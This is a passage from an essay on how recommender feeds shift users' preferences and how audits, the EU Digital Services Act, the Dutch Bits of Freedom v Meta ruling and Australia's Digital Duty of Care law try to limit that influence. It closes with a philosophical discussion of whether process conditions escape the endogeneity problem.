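A feed chosen by the user best fits the idea that people should direct what they see. But few people choose their own feed, and those who do are not typical users. A platform could show a set-up screen to randomly selected users, but the selections of people who rush through it would hardly count as choices.

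None of these baselines is right for every purpose, so a platform should report its gap against more than one. It should also name them before it sees the figures, because otherwise it could pick the ones that show the smallest gap.

### Comparing feeds instead of people

All of these limits require some estimate of what people want. An auditor could avoid making this estimate by comparing the feeds of two imaginary users who differ in one respect, as Cen and Shah (2020) proposed in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*. For example, the auditor could check that a platform shows similar adverts to two people who are identical except for their sexual orientation.

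*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) adapts this test to compare a person's feed with a *baseline feed* of content they have agreed to see. The baseline could be the chronological feed or, by default, a random selection of content from the friends, pages and accounts the person follows. The auditor makes up user profiles and runs each one through both the platform's algorithm and the baseline. The auditor then shuffles the two feeds, fits a statistical model to each, and checks whether the models differ by more than chance would explain. The audit requires neither the platform's code nor any real user's data.

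Suppose every post has a position on a political scale, the posts in both feeds have a standard deviation of 1, and the auditor estimates only the average position. With 30 posts in each feed and a 1% rate of false alarms, the platform fails if the averages differ by more than about 0.67. If the standard deviation doubles in both feeds, the allowed difference doubles to about 1.33, because variety makes the averages harder to tell apart. Cen and colleagues see this as an advantage because it encourages platforms to show more diverse content. They also prove that a platform can pass the audit without losing revenue if it can vary some aspect of the content that doesn't affect revenue.

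The allowed difference also depends on how many posts the auditor examines. It falls to about 0.18 with 400 posts, which is about a day's viewing for a typical user of the platform that Luo and colleagues studied. A feed could therefore pass an audit of 30 posts and fail an audit of 400, so a regulation would have to specify the sample size.

The audit is supposed to guarantee that a user would make similar decisions after seeing either the platform's feed or the baseline feed. That seems too optimistic, because the model treats each post as an independent draw and ignores the order. Sharely could show Alice the concert advert straight after her friends' party photos and still pass, as long as the baseline contained the same mix of posts. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) considers audits over a period of time, which Cen and Shah's earlier model left out. Cen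 and colleagues concede that if a user follows conspiracy theorists, the platform's feed will generally have to contain conspiracy theories to match the baseline. They recommend their audit as one rule among several.

### Simulated users and real ones

The evidence for these methods comes from theory and simulation. Carroll and colleagues tested the shift penalty on simulated users in a setting designed to reward manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated recommender, and Cen and colleagues used a toy model that represented each post as a single number. Only small worked examples support the no-influence rule and ParetoUD, and Kanwal and Tran report no experiments.

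Researchers have, however, measured influence on real people against a baseline. Gauthier and colleagues did so on X, using the chronological feed as the baseline. Kanwal and Tran cite a study from before the 2018 US elections in which people who lost access to Facebook consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. That comes close to a comparison with no system. They also cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the feed shifted the emotions people expressed. None of these studies set a limit on influence and tested whether a recommender could keep to it.

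A platform could run that test by randomly assigning volunteers to its current feed, a feed with an influence limit, or a baseline feed, and offering all of them the same fixed choices every month. The results would show how far each feed had moved people from the baseline, without relying on a model's estimate of their preferences. They would also show how much the limit reduced viewing time, and whether the reduction was close to the 30% loss in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

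## Laws that already test the process

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how platforms treat their users but sets no limit on how far a feed may shift people's tastes. Three of its articles come close to the transparency and control conditions.

| Article | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms, except small companies | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions |
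| 27 | The same platforms | State the recommender's main parameters and any options for changing them. If there are several options, let users switch at any time, from the place where the recommendations appear |
| 38 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |

Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests. Article 25 does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

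Article 27 requires platforms to disclose any options users have for changing how content is ranked, but it doesn't require platforms to offer any. A smaller video app could comply by stating that it ranks by expected watch time and that users can't change this. Only Article 38 guarantees users a choice, and it applies only to the largest services.

### What platforms have to disclose

Under Article 27, a platform's terms and conditions must state the most important criteria behind its recommendations and explain their relative importance. Bob could learn roughly how his app chooses videos. The platform would not have to tell him why it showed him a particular video or how his viewing had changed.

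Some disclosures have fallen short of even this. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, shows that Facebook's page on the main parameters behind its notifications appeared blank before an update in March 2025. An auditor can easily fail a blank page, but the article is less help in judging a page that is full but vague.

Fabbri's thesis also compares the controls on short-video platforms by how easily users can reach the feedback options and whether they can give a reason for disliking a video, filter keywords, and amend or withdraw earlier feedback. An auditor could check each of these in a few minutes.

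To study how people use such controls, Fabbri built a realistic short-video platform. It has sliders for topics and diversity, and boxes where users enter how many videos they want from each of two algorithms. The thesis compares the controls people used with the ones they said they preferred. Regulators could ask platforms for the same comparison, since a control that users say they like but never use does little to change their feeds.

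### A choice that lasts

The best test of these rules so far is a court case in the Netherlands. Meta already offered feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom objected that they were hard to find and did not stay selected. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the group and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued.

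On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in preliminary proceedings that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains the reasoning. Choosing a feed without profiling takes deliberate action, so the judge did not accept that someone who merely moved from the home page to Reels had decided to undo that choice. Making people choose again at every visit led to "choice fatigue", which the judge also considered contrary to Article 25.

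The order, as restated in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), required Meta to keep a user's choice of feed when the user moved to another section or closed the app. It also required Meta to make the option "directly and easily accessible" in the sections the judge listed. Anyone with a phone can check the first requirement by choosing the feed, closing the app and opening it again, without access to Meta's code or an estimate of what the user wants.

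The second part leaves more room for argument. On appeal, Bits of Freedom said that the small downward arrow beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app was not clear enough. The judges disagreed, because such arrows commonly open a menu. They relied on Meta's explanation, which nobody had contradicted, and cited no evidence of how many users find the setting. A short usability test with a few dozen people would have been more informative.

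The judge had given Meta two weeks to make the changes. The case was urgent because a national election was due on October 29, but Meta said the work would take at least six to twelve months. The appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of December, and Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling and too late for the election. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March.

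The penalty for non-compliance was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, a maximum reached after 50 days. In March 2026 the appeal court doubled the maximum to €10 million, or 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

In this appeal, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, but it plans to contest the finding in full proceedings. Fabbri reports that Meta has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, and that Facebook and Instagram users elsewhere in the EU still have the old version.

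Two gaps remain even for Dutch users. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reports in *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* that people who chose the alternative feed lost direct access to features such as private messages. The appeal court did not decide whether this was lawful, because Bits of Freedom had not made a claim on that point. The order also protects only the choice of feed, so a user who keeps the personalised feed and asks for fewer disaster videos has no similar assurance that her request will last.

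### Which feed is the alternative?

A feed without profiling can still influence people. The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* notes that TikTok's unprofiled feed for Europe, announced in 2023, shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. If moon-landing theories became popular enough, Bob could still see them after turning profiling off.

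Australia's Parliament passed a law known as the Digital Duty of Care on November 25, 2026. According to *My Feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), the law would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed of either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow.

The government's September draft did not include this choice. The law firm Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026) explains that the plan depended on giving the communications minister the power to require "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how a service's features work for them. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the vote gave the minister such powers, but that the detailed rules are still under consultation. The wider duty takes effect after 12 months.

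Those rules will have to define a "following" feed. GeekRadar points out that the government's description covers which accounts supply the posts but not how the platform orders them. A platform might therefore rank friends' posts by expected engagement and still comply.

The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a recommender too broadly. Its definition covers any service that can select material using information associated with a user's account. Read literally, that includes the list of accounts the user follows, so even a chronological feed would count as a recommender. The DSA's reference to profiling is a better test, because showing a user posts from accounts she chose to follow does not involve predicting her interests.

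The possible penalties are much larger than in the Dutch case. A court can fine a company up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) adds that Australians will be able to sue for damages themselves, a right the Greens obtained in return for their support.

### Opting in, opting out and having to choose

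Under an opt-out rule, people get the personalised feed until they turn it off. Under an opt-in rule, they get it only after agreeing to it. A third kind of rule would make everyone choose. Opt-out and opt-in rules lead to different results because some people would never open the settings. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 200 would make an effort to get the personalised feed, 100 would make an effort to avoid it, and 700 would keep whatever they were given. Then 900 would get the personalised feed under an opt-out rule, and 200 under an opt-in rule.

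| Rule | Personalised feed | Following feed |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 900 | 100 |
| Opt-in | 200 | 800 |
| Everyone must choose | 200 plus some of the 700 | 100 plus the rest of the 700 |

In the last row, the wording and order of the buttons could decide what most people get. A platform that put "Keep my personalised experience" in bright blue above a grey "See less relevant posts" would probably keep most of the 700. So a rule that makes everyone choose needs something like Article 25 alongside it.

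Good figures on what people choose are scarce. About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using X's chronological feed, but the sample consisted of active users who had joined a paid study. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, invited bids for research on, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

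The campaign group Teach Us Consent had asked Australia for an opt-in rule. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* reports that the Greens wanted one too. Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media* reports that the government called its plan neither opt-in nor opt-out, because the tools would provide both options. Teach Us Consent now considers the result consistent with its approach. Whether the group is right depends on what happens to users who swipe the notification away, because if they stay on the personalised feed, the rule is opt-out for them.

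The group has since taken its campaign to Britain, with support from several charities and former prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) describes a poll of 1,966 British adults, commissioned by the group, in which 90% were worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health. But people can worry about children's feeds and still want a personalised feed for themselves. Asked about the campaign, the British government pointed to its social media ban for under-16s, which does not give adults a choice.

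Opt-in is the better rule if the aim is consent, since doing nothing is poor evidence that someone agrees to be influenced. But a new user who taps "yes" has not yet seen the feed, so the platform should ask her again after a few months.

### When compliance changes little

A platform could obey all these rules and still influence most of its users much as before. Fabbri ends the article on the Dutch case by asking whether people will use greater control if they get it. Switching may also come too late, since Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable change in people's political views after moving them off X's algorithm.

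The Australian research centre ADM+S welcomes users being able to turn off personalisation, but asks why a handful of companies have so much control over the systems that organise people's attention. It wants governments to encourage open networks that separate the social network from the ranking, as Bluesky does.

When Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan, he said, "This is not about giving government control, it is about giving people control." By that standard, a woman who understands her options and keeps the personalised feed has the control the law was meant to give her, even if the feed continues to change her. That seems right for her, but it does not help people who never understood that they had a choice.

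Regulators can also examine the default itself. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services, including their recommenders, pose to society. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed how addictive design affects users' physical and mental wellbeing. Fabbri reports that the Commission named highly personalised recommendations among the features that encourage compulsive scrolling and put the brain into "autopilot mode". In 2025 the Commission also consulted the public on going beyond the DSA with a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would deal with addictive design and deceptive interfaces.

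The findings against Meta cover users who never open the settings, whom a settings menu can't affect. But the findings are preliminary and concern the quality of Meta's risk assessment. A company could respond with a better assessment and modest changes, and only a comparison with a baseline would show whether its influence on users had fallen.

The Australian draft required providers to assess risks in writing at least once a year and before any change that could create new risks. It also required them to record how well they expected their safeguards to work, and why. Carroll and colleagues want similar forecasts from designers. According to Mallesons, the regulator could also approve researchers' use of fake accounts. This would give audits like the one with cloned TikTok accounts a clear legal basis.

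However, these assessments cover only harm, and not every preference shift is legally harmful. A streaming service that moved its listeners towards cheaper music would probably have nothing to report. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) doubts that the Australian duty would cover even risks to democracy or fundamental rights, which are central to the DSA.

The draft classed recommenders among the features with "negative behavioural impacts" and required social media services not to operate them for children under 16. This rule needs no test of transparency or control, but it also rules out recommenders that would meet both conditions.

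### Erasing a profile, and responding to reasons

The law gives some support to one half of the reversibility condition. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, which could support a profile reset. Article 38 of the DSA does less, because it requires a platform to offer a feed that doesn't use the profile but not to delete the profile. A user who switched back after a year might therefore get her old recommendations again. None of these laws entitles Bob to help recovering his earlier beliefs, and it is hard to imagine what a court could order.

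Reasons-responsiveness has a closer legal relative in the EU's AI Act. The Act has no rules specifically for recommenders, which Fabbri's thesis discusses as a possible missed opportunity, but it has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The main ban applies if:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
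- they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Alice's two concert tickets would almost certainly not count as significant harm. Suppose instead that Sharely had learned to show betting adverts to people who had just lost money, and that many of them gambled away their savings. The harm would be serious enough, but a regulator would still have to show that the technique was subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The gamblers can see the adverts, and perhaps nobody at Sharely meant to exploit their losses. An unintended effect can meet the second requirement, but the technique may not meet the first, for the same reason that Graff judged influence by risk instead of intent.

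The second and third requirements are easier to test. Researchers could run a variation test on the odds and timing of the adverts, then compare how much people lose with and without the targeting. Since the ban covers groups as well as individuals, these average effects could serve as evidence.

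## Whether the four conditions escape the endogeneity problem

The Amsterdam judge did not need to ask whether anyone enjoyed their feed to establish that Meta's setting did not last. A satisfaction survey depends on users' answers, and a feed that changes what people want can also change how they answer. Whether the four conditions on influence share this weakness depends on how they are measured.

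### The swap test

A thought experiment can show whether a condition escapes the endogeneity problem. Suppose Bob's app has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, and an assessor has a full record of what the app showed and told him, which controls worked and what a reset would have taken. She uses the record to decide whether the app met the condition. Then she imagines that the same process had left Bob with other preferences, such as his original ones or a passion for gardening, and decides again. If her verdict is the same whatever preferences she imagines, the condition escapes the problem.

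This swap test is not an established method, and it produces arguments rather than experimental findings. It can only be done in imagination, because if Bob had really come to love gardening, he would have clicked on other videos and the app would have responded differently, so the process would not have been the same.

User approval does not escape the endogeneity problem, because the app can change whether users approve. Suppose 90% of converted users approve of how the app treated them, compared with 30% of other users. If the app converts 893 of its 1,000 users, 836 will approve. If it converts nobody, only 300 will. With a pass mark of 50%, the app passes because it changed its users. The number of taps needed for a reset, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many users the app converts.

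Approval can also change without any influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, more than 400 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and some pairs came up again in later sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The question "Do you approve of how your feed has changed you?" involves many trade-offs, so the answers might be unstable even on an app that had changed nobody.

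### Two ways to check each condition

Each condition has a version that relies on users' reactions and a version that relies mostly on facts about the system.

| Condition | Checked by facts | Checked by users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explanations cite signals that affected the ranking | Users feel well informed |
| Control | Rejecting a topic removes it from the feed | Users like the controls, or use them |
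| Reversibility | A reset account gets the same feed as a new one | Users are happy with the reset, or seldom want it |
| Reasons-responsiveness | Choices change when accuracy or price changes | Users say they had good reasons |

Everything in the right-hand column can change in the swap. Converted Bob feels well informed because he thinks he has learned what the authorities are hiding. He has no complaints about the controls because he doesn't want to change anything, and he can give reasons for every video he watches.

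Such reactions are still useful for other purposes. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) describes a study in which 19 people tried a prototype interface and reported how transparent and controllable it seemed. Twelve felt they had little control over existing recommenders, and seven suspected these systems eavesdropped on their chats with friends. A designer would want to know about that suspicion, but only inspecting the software could show whether it was correct.

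How often people use a control depends heavily on its design, even though counting use seems more objective than asking whether they like it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe how companies discourage an action by making it slower or needlessly complicated. Defaults also affect use. In the earlier example of opt-in and opt-out rules, 700 of the 1,000 users kept whichever feed they were given, so a platform can't treat them as having chosen it. An auditor could avoid the problem by counting the steps to each option, or by randomising the default and reporting how much the results differ.

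The factual versions of transparency and control pass the swap test. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) presents a recommender that describes each user in a plain-language profile the user can read and edit, which makes both conditions unusually easy to check. An auditor could delete "enjoys videos about faked moon landings" from a profile and see whether those videos disappear. The result does not depend on what the user thinks of the videos.

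A profile reset passes for the same reason, but taste recovery fails because how quickly people return to their earlier tastes depends on what they have come to want.

Reasons-responsiveness only partly escapes the endogeneity problem, because it concerns how users decide as well as how the system works. If the assessor swaps Bob's interest in the moon for an interest in gardening, he can still respond to evidence as before. But a preference for exciting stories over true ones is part of how he decides, so swapping it changes his response to evidence and therefore the verdict. This is mostly good, since a feed that stops people caring about the truth should fail. But it also lets a platform pass by training its users to respond to whichever reasons the assessor tests.

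### What someone still has to decide

Even a perfect audit produces only measurements, and someone has to decide which results are good enough. For control, this means deciding which items users must be able to reach. A platform could make 99% of its videos reachable and leave out every one that rebuts Bob's theories. A score that counted all videos equally would barely drop, but giving rebuttals extra weight means deciding that they matter more than other videos.

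To apply the reversibility condition, someone has to decide how much effort it is reasonable for leaving a topic to take. One possible rule is that leaving should take no more effort than getting into it. This is easy to check and requires no opinion about the topic, but a man trying to give up gambling needs leaving to be much easier than getting in. Anyone who demands this for betting but not for gardening is making a judgement about betting.

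The reasons-responsiveness condition requires deciding whose reasons count. A list of reasons based on users' present motives, as Williams's view suggests, would fail the swap test because a feed can change those motives. A list that doesn't depend on those motives, which Parfit's view supports, would pass, but someone other than the users would have to write it. Limits on preference shift require a similar decision about which baseline to measure the shift from.

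Critics could therefore object that process standards are really substantive standards. This is partly true, but the values they assume leave people a lot of freedom. A rule that Bob must be able to find rebuttals within a few minutes assumes that access to rebuttals is worth having, but he can still ignore them. A rule that treats his interest in moon-landing theories as not really his own assumes much more. People who disagree about the moon landing might still agree on the access rule. This defence weakens as the list of items that must be reachable gets longer and more specific, because the list eventually amounts to a judgement about what people should read.

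### Bob gets a reset button

Carroll and colleagues give Bob no say in what his system shows him. Suppose he now has every tool the four conditions could require: a monthly report on how his viewing has changed, a plain-language profile he can edit, controls that all work, and a reset button that clears his history. Bob reads the report, finds nothing wrong with the profile and doesn't press the button.

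An editable profile helps people correct inferences that are wrong or out of date. Bob's profile is neither, because the app has changed him until its description fits him.

Whether a proceduralist must approve depends partly on when Bob got these tools. If he had them from his first day, he saw the reports each month and carried on. If they arrived after his conversion, he had no chance to use them while he might still have objected. His beliefs, app and unused button are the same today in either case, so a standard based only on the present can't distinguish the two histories, whereas Christman's test can because it is based on how the desire developed.

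A machine could in principle take this history into account. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole history can be turned into an ordinary problem with a fixed reward function, as long as each state includes everything that has happened so far. Someone would still have to decide how much the first exposure should count.

If Bob had the tools from the start and responded to reasons throughout, a proceduralist seems bound to accept the process. People who weigh evidence honestly can still reach false conclusions, especially if they start with poorly selected evidence. The proceduralist can say that Bob is wrong about the moon and that the videos are rubbish, but not that the app took away his ability to govern himself.

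If an app led a conspiracy theorist out of his beliefs by exactly the same steps that Bob's app used, and that process was acceptable, then Bob's was too. An app that cured conspiracy theorists by secretly exploiting their tiredness would fail the four conditions, however welcome the result. If Diana's trainer and Bob's app both meet the conditions, someone who still approves only of the trainer must be relying on something else, such as the value of exercise or the truth about the moon. Those are reasonable grounds, but they concern the content of the preferences.

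If Bob got the tools only after his conversion, they do not correct for his first exposure. His decision not to press the button is weak evidence, because the app helped to shape the person who made that decision. But this history need not discredit his preferences forever. If he drops a particular claim when someone shows him that its evidence was forged, he could plausibly reason his way out, so his staying begins to count as evidence. It counts for very little if he dismisses every correction as part of the plot.

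The platform should not press the button for him in either case, because secretly steering him back would be another influence he had not agreed to. It could openly stop recommending conspiracy videos he hasn't asked for and leave him free to search for them.

### When users approve of being changed

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, would object that these checks overlook what users want to become. They argue that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes, and that the only way to tell these from unwelcome ones is to learn people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A system that penalised every preference shift would penalise even this welcome change. They direct this criticism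 at methods that penalise shifts or remove the incentive to cause them.

Franklin and colleagues add *preference-change preferences*, which are about how a preference forms. Someone who wanted to like mushrooms might welcome a series of recipes but not a subliminal message. A platform could ask Bob whether he approves of the process that changed him, which sounds much safer than asking whether he likes his videos.

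But the app can shape that answer too. Suppose its videos convince Bob that people only see the truth when someone pushes them hard. He now approves of the videos, of wanting to watch them and of the pushy methods that made him want to. We could ask whether he approves of how he came to approve of those methods, but the app may have influenced his answer to that question and to any further ones like it. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to make its other changes count as legitimate by changing meta-preferences, but they do not know how easy this would be.

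Part of the defence of the four conditions is that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. This stability delays the endogeneity problem. Suppose that a feed converts 20% of its remaining users each week, as in the earlier model, but changes the meta-preferences of only 2% of those whose meta-preferences are still intact. After ten weeks, it has converted 89% of users but changed the meta-preferences of only 18%, so most answers to questions about meta-preferences would still be independent of the feed. After a year, it has changed the meta-preferences of 65%. A platform that wants to know which changes its users would welcome should therefore ask early and keep the answers.

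We could also end the series of questions by asking what Bob would approve of if he were calm, well informed and in no hurry. Franklin and colleagues point out that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and they might not accept their calm selves as an authority. Whoever designs the idealised Bob has to decide whether to favour his calm judgements over his emotional ones.

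The factual versions of the conditions avoid the regress because they don't depend on Bob's approval at any level. Ashton and Franklin are still right that such checks cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. An app could meet all four conditions and keep offering steak to someone who wants to learn to like mushrooms. Meta-preferences are therefore valuable as instructions people give before the influence starts, but much less valuable for judging it afterwards.

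### Asking before the influence starts

Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask the user for permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content but not about its effect on them.

Original Bob would refuse, and nothing the app did to him later could turn his refusal into consent. Prior consent therefore passes the swap test for the changes it covers. But it does not remove the influence of other apps he used before or of this app's earlier recommendations.

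The wording of the request would matter a lot. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people for their preferences helps to form them, and cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the odds are identical. More people would presumably say yes to "videos that question official accounts" than to "videos that may convince you of something false". An outside body could write the questions, or test several versions and reject any whose wording changed the answers too much.

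Nobody could answer such a question about every video, so consent would have to cover kinds of change, such as becoming more interested in politics. Answers would also have to expire, since a refusal at 18 should not bind someone at 30. But if the app can influence Bob in the meantime, he may say yes at the first renewal because of that influence. A longer interval between renewals protects his earlier decision better but makes it harder for him to change his mind.

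Some changes are also hard to judge in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, that both teach people something they could not have known otherwise and alter their core preferences. Someone who has never been in love can agree to go on a date, but can't fully understand what it might lead to.

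Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find a related difficulty in judging legal interventions by whether people think they are better off. After a life-changing choice, people might be happy whichever option they took, so their own judgement does not show which was better. Paul and Sunstein think that welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the outcomes are comparable. Most recommendations are far less momentous than such choices. Someone can give informed consent to a recommender that helps her exercise more, but it is less clear that anyone could do so for a feed that might reshape their politics over ten years.

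### Letting other people set the standard

Tan and colleagues argue that the target for an AI system should be standards suited to its social role, not preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. This already happens in part, because people who rate chatbot answers for training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they personally like it. On this view, preferences are evidence about what people value, but the standards can take precedence over them.

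Tan and colleagues suggest holding a general assistant to the ideal of a good human assistant, who admits to being unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them, and lets their values develop without manipulating them. Systems with narrower roles would need their own standards. A news feed might have to be accurate, for example, but that standard would matter little for a music app.

The ideal of a good assistant does not define manipulation, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. The four conditions could fill part of this gap. Negotiation could also set the thresholds that the conditions lack, such as how difficult it can reasonably be to leave.

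A standard that an outside body set last year will not change if Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. But the swap test can also apply to a whole population. If 55% of voters favour a strict limit on influence, and their feeds persuade one in five of those supporters that it is unnecessary, support falls to 44% and the limit may never pass. Economists have a similar worry. *Endogenous preferences* considers whether normative economics is still possible when preferences adapt to circumstances, and discusses two proposals that emphasise institutions.

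Tan and colleagues require more than a simple majority. One version of their view requires an agreement that benefits all stakeholders compared with a fair starting position. A more demanding version requires a justification to each stakeholder that nobody could reasonably reject. A platform should find it harder to influence whether this second standard is met than to shift a majority vote, because it would have to supply good arguments as well as change opinions. But people can still disagree about what is reasonable, and their feeds may influence those judgments too.

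Who takes part also matters. For judgements about harm, Tan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to prioritize the people most directly affected, partly because they often know most about the effects. For beauty videos, those people would include teenagers who watch them every day, but their feeds may have done the most to shape their views. A panel could include them alongside people who have left the platform or never joined it. All of its members would still be subject to outside influence, but no single recommender would have shaped everyone's views.

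### Rules that both Bobs could accept

ParetoUD lets every version of a person veto what the system does, so it often permits only inaction. A variant not among Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives would let Bob's earlier and later selves veto the rules for influencing him instead of individual outcomes.

Original Bob and converted Bob will not agree about conspiracy videos, but they might agree that the app must never steer them secretly. Original Bob does not want it to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, converted Bob does not want it to turn him back, and neither can be sure which way the next update will push him. Monthly reports and a working reset would protect them both.

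If both must agree, the app can't turn a failure into a pass by inducing Bob's approval, because it can't change what he would have accepted before he used it. It could still turn a pass into a failure, for example if the videos convinced Bob that disclosure rules were themselves a plot. So the variant doesn't fully pass the swap test, but it gives the platform no reason to manufacture approval.

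The variant would probably produce few rules. Converted Bob might well reject a requirement to show him rebuttals, the rule original Bob would most want for him. The platform would also need a record of what original Bob accepted, so it would have to ask him when he signed up.

### Good process, bad results

The four process conditions rule out some ways of influencing people, but they do not determine what to recommend, so a recommender also needs a goal. A feed of randomly chosen videos with an honest label, a working mute button and an instant reset might meet all four conditions and still be useless.

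The obvious solution is to treat the conditions as constraints and choose the feed with the highest preference score among those that meet them. Some of that score may still come from changing what users want, so the endogeneity problem remains. But as far as the audit can tell, those changes were at least visible and possible to resist. A system that optimises for the score will tend to find forms of influence that the audit misses, so auditors would have to keep changing their tests.

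A sound process can also leave people worse off. Suppose a woman sees the true odds on every betting advert, can turn the adverts off with one tap, and would stop betting if the odds got worse. She bets anyway and loses her savings. The reply that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes would be fair if she had spent a weekend's wages, but it is less convincing if the platform could foresee that a certain share of its users would ruin themselves.

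A separate limit on serious harm would cover her case. This limit would be openly substantive, because someone would have to decide which losses are serious enough to prevent. But it could pass the swap test as well as any process condition does, because she has lost her savings whether or not she regrets the bets.
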